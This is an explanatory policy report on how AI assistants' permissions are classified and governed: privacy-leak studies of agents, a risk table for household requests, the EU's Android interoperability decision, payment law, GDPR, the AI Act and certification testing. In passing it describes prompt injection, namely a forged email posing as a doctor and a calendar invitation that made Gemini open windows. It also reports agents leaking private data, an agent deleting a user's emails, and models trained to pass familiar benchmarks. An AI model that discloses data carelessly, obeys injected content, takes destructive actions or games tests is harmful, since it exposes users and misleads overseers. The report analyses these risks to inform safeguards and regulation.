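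Models often share too much when nobody explicitly asks them to judge what is appropriate to share. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents ordinary tasks, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contained personal items. Twelve of the agents disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios. Being good at the task did not prevent leaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included it in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. The researchers had selected scenarios that tended to make other models leak, so these rates are a poor guide to how often leaks happen in daily use. Simple countermeasures cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points.

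Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar stress test in *AgentCIScope*, with 12 agents and 936 tasks. On average, the agents leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and social security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. This resembles how a fixed list behaves, protecting recognizably secret information but missing information that is sensitive only when certain people see it. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since a booking is more likely than a card number to appear beside something the agent needs.

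The theory can also be hard to apply. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may work across many settings at once, and that the norms that apply may be hard to identify in advance. A model may guess them wrong, and an attacker can supply a false context. For example, an email that falsely claims to come from the user's doctor might persuade a model that sending medical records is proper.

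### Six requests

The table applies the rule from the start of this section to six invented requests. When a rating is high and the user cannot undo the result, the assistant also checks the user's identity.

| Request | Direct harm | Can the user undo it? | Sensitivity of the data | Effect on others | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this week's calendar to the user | Low | Nothing to undo | Moderate | Low | Go ahead |
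| Email a friend to confirm lunch | Low | No | Low | Low | Go ahead |
| Email a new plumber the user's address and phone number | Moderate | No | Moderate | Low | Ask |
| Permanently delete 400 old photos | Moderate | No | Moderate | Low | Ask |
| Pay the usual $85 electricity bill to the usual account | Low | Only if the company agrees | Low | Low | Go ahead |
| Unlock the front door | High | No, if somebody has already come in | Low | High | Ask and check identity |

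Some households would rate these requests differently. A family short of money might want the assistant to ask before making any payment, and someone whose calendar is full of therapy sessions might rate access to it as highly sensitive.

Now suppose the user asks the assistant to read the calendar and tell their manager why they can't come in on Thursday, and the calendar shows a hospital appointment. The information and the person it concerns are the same as before, but the recipient is now an employer, and the disclosure can't be undone. The request therefore moves from "go ahead" to "ask". A read-only label on the calendar tool would be correct in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish them. The harness can let the assistant read the calendar without asking, then have it check with the user before sending the message, perhaps offering "I have an appointment" as an alternative.

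The request to delete the photos drops from "ask" to "go ahead" if the assistant puts them in a bin that keeps them for 30 days, because the user can restore them. The assistant should still send a notification, since a user who doesn't know the photos are gone is unlikely to restore them in time. The lower class also applies only if the assistant doesn't have permission to empty the bin.

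## Who decides which features are sensitive

A family short of money can have its assistant ask before every payment only if the assistant offers that setting. Before the assistant asks the user for approval, several other people and companies, including some that make money from these choices, have usually decided what it can do, what it has to ask about and what it may never access.

### From the phone to the regulator

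The owner of the operating system controls how an assistant reaches everything else on the device. On the iPhone, Siri acts inside other companies' apps through App Intents, a framework that Apple introduced in 2022. An app's developer describes an action, such as starting a workout or opening a document, in a standard form, and Siri can then run it. Apple decides what the form can contain and which software may use it. Android's equivalent is AppFunctions. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google has reserved AppFunctions for its own assistants, along with Computer Control, which operates an app by imitating the user's behavior in a separate virtual window.

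App developers choose which of their actions to offer. A bank might offer "show my balance" and leave out "send money". App Intents also lets a developer require an unlocked phone before an action runs, so the bank could keep balances off a locked screen. But Computer Control presses the buttons that a person would press, so an assistant could still use the bank's payment screen even if the bank offers no payment action, unless Android gives the bank a way to refuse.

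The assistant's developer sets the defaults and decides whether anyone can change them. By default, agents shared by teams in ChatGPT ask before any action that changes something in a connected app. For some apps, people can switch this to "Never ask", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. OpenAI gives users of dots less choice about transferring money, which they must do themselves even if they would prefer to delegate it.

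At work, an administrator can restrict which of the developer's features employees use. OpenAI enables dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, but administrators can manage access to them, including personal dots, and control their computer capabilities, connected apps and messaging, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. For connected apps in general, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* distinguishes who can use an app from when ChatGPT asks before using it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list further controls from October, including plugin access by role and the option to exclude Outlook emails by sensitivity label. With role-based access, an administrator could give an accounting plugin only to the finance team.

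Users can further restrict what the assistant can access, for example by not connecting an app. A legislator or regulator can overrule all the companies involved, and can forbid users to waive a check, as European payment law does.

| Decider | What they know best | What they gain | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the operating system | Faults and malicious apps across millions of devices | Fewer security scandals, and possibly a lead for its own assistant | Regulators and courts |
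| Assistant's developer | How its model fails in tests and in use | More customers if the assistant does more, less blame if it asks more | The system owner, administrators, regulators and courts |
| App's developer | What each action does and whether anyone can undo it | Fewer disputes, and customers who keep opening the app and seeing its ads | The system owner, and in effect any assistant that works through the screen |
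| Employer's administrator | Which files are confidential and who needs them | Fewer leaks to answer for | The employer's management, and the developer, which chooses what controls exist |
| User | The purpose of the task and the state of the household | Convenience or peace of mind | Nearly everyone above, and the law |
| Legislator or regulator | Complaints and evidence from many companies | Safer or more competitive markets, and political credit | Courts, and a later legislature |

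The user knows most about a particular task but can choose only from the options the others have left available. The system owner's decisions affect the most people, but the owner knows very little about any one request. It makes sense for the owner to set minimum protections that suit almost everybody, such as requiring the phone to be unlocked before the assistant can open a front door, and to leave finer decisions to people closer to the task. This arrangement is harder to justify when the owner profits from setting the minimum too high.

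### A system owner with its own assistant

Google makes both Android and the Gemini assistant. If it classifies screen automation as too sensitive for outside companies, it protects users from careless or malicious assistants, but it also protects Gemini from competitors. Either motive would lead to the same decision, so outsiders cannot infer Google's reasons from the decision alone.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses this conflict. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires Google to give competing services the same access to Android's features as its own services have, free of charge. The Commission, the EU's executive body, opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what this means for AI assistants and adopted its decision on July 16.

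The decision covers 11 features. Some, such as a wake word like "Hey Google", start an assistant. Others let the assistant collect information from apps and sensors, act inside other apps, change the phone's settings or run models on the phone's own hardware. Google may not require an assistant to be the phone's default to get access. If Google adds a function to one of these features for Gemini, it must give competitors the function at the same time.

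About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android phones. The European Commission argues that competitors cannot offer an equally powerful assistant while only Gemini has deep access to these phones. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, explains why partial access would not be enough. An assistant has to start easily, see the relevant information, carry out the task and run quickly, and a gap in any one of these could make fair competition unrealistic. For example, few people would switch to an assistant that could find their flight number but could not put it in a message.

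Google objects that giving outside apps deep permissions bypasses hardware safeguards and risks a security catastrophe, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*. Before the final decision, EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, argued in its briefing *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) that the Commission had designed the measures for conversational assistants, with no mechanism for revising access rights as assistants begin to act without continuous supervision. It proposed opening app-level access to everyone but reserving deep system access for products certified under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

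An assistant that can read every app and press every button is dangerous because it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Each additional company with that access is another target for attackers, and some will have smaller security teams than Google. But the danger also applies to Gemini, which the researchers used to open a user's windows with a calendar invitation. The risk depends on what an assistant can reach and how well its maker defends it, and Google's ownership of Gemini doesn't guarantee limited access or a strong defense.

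### A compromise over certification

The final decision accepts part of the security argument. For five of the 11 features, Google may admit only assistants that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity:

- screen automation
- structured integration with apps, such as AppFunctions
- integration with the operating system and its settings
- central access to data that apps store on the phone
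- context-aware intelligence, which suggests actions without waiting for a request

Google and independent certifiers will check whether an assistant qualifies. Google must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027 and final terms by May 1, when applications open. Each assessment may take up to four weeks. The features must be ready with Android 18, by August 1, 2027, but Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

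Surprisingly, the list of five does not include ambient data, a feature that gives an assistant a continuous stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. It would rate high on both data sensitivity and effects on others, because a microphone picks up everybody in the room. The Commission requires the same conditions for consent and awareness as apply to Google, and perhaps it considered these sufficient. But context-aware intelligence also requires consent and is on the list.

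Wolters Kluwer objects that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones most valuable to a competitor. Google writes the detailed criteria, approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. One condition, that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", has no measurable threshold. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm, but the measures do not specify how strong that evidence must be.

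The Commission had taken a harder line with Apple in an earlier decision about access to iPhone features, when it refused to let the gatekeeper decide at its own discretion who would get access. It also rejected distrust of outside companies as a justification, because nobody else can verify whether a gatekeeper trusts a company. The commentary suggests that the Commission now sees AI agents as a different kind of risk from the connected devices in the Apple case. That is a plausible reason for a stricter test, since a faulty agent, unlike faulty headphones, could empty a bank account, but it does not explain why a competitor should administer the test.

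Outsiders will also have less information to check Google's conduct. The April draft would have required Google to supply public versions of a series of progress reports. The final measures require a public version of only the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for the others. Developers who cannot see how Google is implementing a feature will find it harder to show that their own access is worse.

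The decision is binding, although the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) notes that this procedure does not itself lead to fines. A gatekeeper that fails to comply can face a separate investigation and a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Google announced on September 29 that it had appealed. Its senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). Google also argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). The case is before the EU General Court in Luxembourg (Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). An appeal there does not by itself suspend a decision,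 so Google has to keep preparing for the 2027 deadlines unless the judges order otherwise.

### What the law already settles

For payments, European legislators have already done much of the classification. Since September 2019, EU rules have required strong customer authentication for most online payments that a customer starts. The bank must check at least two of three things, each independent of the others: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). Customers must also pass this check to access their bank account online, although a bank may let them view the balance and recent transactions for up to 180 days before repeating it.

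Authentication for an online payment has to be linked to a specific amount and payee, so the bank must reject the payment if a compromised assistant substitutes another account after the user approves.

Under the rules' published exceptions, a bank may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, within limits on the number or total value of consecutive payments. It may also skip it for a payee on the customer's trusted list, or for a series of equal payments to the same payee. Creating or changing the list or the series requires the full check. The customer cannot insist on an exception. If the bank doesn't require strong authentication and the payment turns out to be unauthorized, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that chooses to skip the check therefore pays for some of its mistakes, which is rarely true of an assistant's developer.

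Strong authentication does not help much when a user approves a forged invoice, because the user did authorize the payment. Another rule, in force since October 2025, helps by requiring banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer and warn the customer if they do not match. If an assistant prepares the transfer, the warning still has to reach the user and not just the model.

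The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists categories of sensitive data, including health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A company needs a special justification, such as explicit consent, to use them. Bank records are not on the list, although many people would guard them more closely than their union membership. For bank records, as for other personal data, a company must still use only what its purpose requires, and Article 25 applies the same principle to its default settings.

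These duties generally do not apply to a private person acting for purely household purposes. When the tenant's assistant forwards the landlord's bank details to a stranger, any duty under the GDPR probably falls on the company that runs the assistant. How far that duty goes is less clear, because the company may argue that it was only processing the data on the tenant's instructions.

Article 14 of the AI Act would give users a stronger guarantee, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to overreliance, override their output and stop them safely. The Act defines high risk mainly by a system's purpose. It covers safety components of certain regulated products and a list of uses that includes choosing job applicants, grading exams and assessing creditworthiness, but not paying household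 bills or answering a tenant's email.

An employer who used an assistant to rank job applicants would come under the high-risk rules, but a user who gave the same assistant access to their email, bank account and front door lock usually would not. The rules for the listed purposes were postponed in 2026 and now apply from December 2027. A definition of high risk based on an assistant's permissions would match the danger better than one based on purpose alone, but it would have to exempt assistants with modest permissions so that a program that edits shopping lists would not need the same paperwork as a credit-scoring system.

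### Official guidance on agents

Most official advice specifically for agents is voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organizations to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, and to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially a high-stakes or irreversible one. Developers use much the same criteria. The framework leaves the classification to the organization that deploys the agent, which works for a company with a security department. In a household, either the user or the assistant's developer has to make the classification.

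In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity center asked for comments on how organizations should identify agents and authorize their actions. NIST's standards are normally voluntary for private companies, but they can still shift some power away from individual platforms. If two assistants use the same definition of permission to send messages, a user can compare them and an administrator can apply one policy to both.

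Data protection authorities have concentrated on responsibility. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that organizations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or use. The report gives the ICO's early views and is not formal guidance. In February 2026, the month OpenClaw deleted emails from Summer Yue's inbox, the Dutch authority warned people not to run OpenClaw or similar agents on systems that hold sensitive data. Such a warning can appear within weeks, but it has no effect on people who never hear of it. The Android measures will take about 18 months from the opening of the proceedings to the first deadline for the features.

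### When the user's choice is not enough

The Commission relies heavily on consent in its Android decision, since users will choose their assistants and decide which features each one can access. This respects people's differences and lets them leave an assistant they distrust. However, many people never actively choose. Jachimowicz and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies of defaults found that preselecting an option shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations on average, though the effect varied considerably. Google valued defaults enough to pay $26.3 billion in 2021 for default placement of its search engine, according to evidence in a US antitrust case.

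An employee whose company leaves dots enabled has not necessarily chosen to have one. Yan's participants had to select every rule themselves, and they mostly chose "ask". A product that preselected "allow" would probably get many more "allow" rules from similar people. Presenting those rules as the users' preferences would be misleading, because the developer made most of the decision.

An assistant still needs default settings, since it has to do something before its user opens the settings. A developer can defend a cautious default for payments because users who dislike the confirmation questions will notice them and change the setting. With a permissive default, nothing alerts users until something goes wrong. Too many cautious defaults would bring back approval fatigue, so the argument for them is strongest when actions are rare and hard to reverse.

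On a shared device, one person's choice affects everybody. A kitchen speaker usually has one account holder but responds to the whole household. If the account holder connects the front door lock, their flatmates share the risk of a burglary without having agreed to it. An account holder could also misuse the assistant to read a partner's calendar, or to unlock the door after moving out.

One possible rule would let any resident restrict access to a shared lock but require everyone to agree before widening it. This would protect the flatmates from an account holder's carelessness. It could also let a cautious flatmate take voice control of the door away from a disabled resident who depends on it. The household might need an exception for accessibility, and someone would have to decide who qualifies. A software setting is unlikely to resolve such a disagreement well.

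People outside the household cannot consent in any practical way. The European Commission gives the example of an assistant that shows users their flight number when a partner messages to ask for it. The feature is useful, but the assistant has to process the partner's message, and the partner may never have agreed to that. The landlord in the tenant's email and a visitor near an open microphone are in the same position. Asking each of them for consent would produce far more requests than anyone could answer.

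Consent is a good reason to let people risk their own money if they made a real choice and understood it. A user who sets a $50 monthly cap knows roughly what they could lose. Consent is a much weaker justification when someone else bears the loss. Car owners cannot choose to drive without brakes, however well they understand the danger, because other people use the road.

### Remedies and their costs

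Companies could start by agreeing on common categories of sensitive actions. If every assistant used separate categories for "send money" and "unlock a door" and defined them the same way, users would not have to learn a new scheme for each product, and app developers could label their actions once. The payment rules show that such categories can include precise thresholds and exceptions. But common categories would need regular review because they go out of date. EPICENTER criticizes access rights that nobody can revise, and the same criticism applies to any fixed scheme.

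System owners could also publish what they restrict and why. An entry for screen automation might list the harm Google fears, the evidence for it, the assistants that have access and the date of the next review. App makers could then challenge weak reasons, and users could see whether Gemini has an exemption. Google could reasonably object that a detailed list would help attackers find gaps, but it could keep its detection methods private and still publish the harm, the conditions for access and which products meet them.

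Outside testing would make it harder for a system owner to hide behind vague criteria. A certifier could run the same attacks on Gemini and its competitors and publish a maximum failure rate for access. The certifier would have to interpret a perfect score carefully. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent tests, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the true success rate is approximately:

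3 ÷ *n*

An assistant that withstood all 629 of AgentDojo's security tests could still fail against about 0.5% of similar attacks. This estimate assumes that real attacks resemble the tests, but human attackers adapt, and a developer can train a model to pass a familiar benchmark. An update to the model may also make an old result worthless. Certifiers would need fresh attacks and repeated tests, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A fee that rises with the number of users might reduce the disadvantage for small companies.

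App makers and assistant developers should also be able to appeal to someone the system owner did not appoint. The hardest question is whether a suspended assistant should keep its access during the appeal. Keeping access could let a dangerous product go on harming users, but removing it could let a mistaken or self-interested suspension ruin a small company before anyone hears the case. One solution is to let the system owner suspend only the affected feature immediately, with the suspension ending after a short fixed period unless an independent reviewer finds enough evidence to extend it. For example, an assistant suspected of misusing screen automation could still answer questions and set timers.

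Liability would give developers a reason to classify features carefully even when no regulator is checking. A new EU directive extends product liability to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. People who never bought or used the product can also claim, so the owner's flatmate could seek compensation if a defective assistant switched on an oven and started a fire.

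The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. The permanent deletion of 400 family photos might therefore qualify, but a $240 payment to the wrong plumber would not. The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business, so it may not cover some of the most experimental agents.

Greater liability could lead some developers to request approval for every action and then argue that users had agreed to whatever went wrong. Courts could discourage this by giving little weight to an approval when the request was uninformative or was one of dozens that day.
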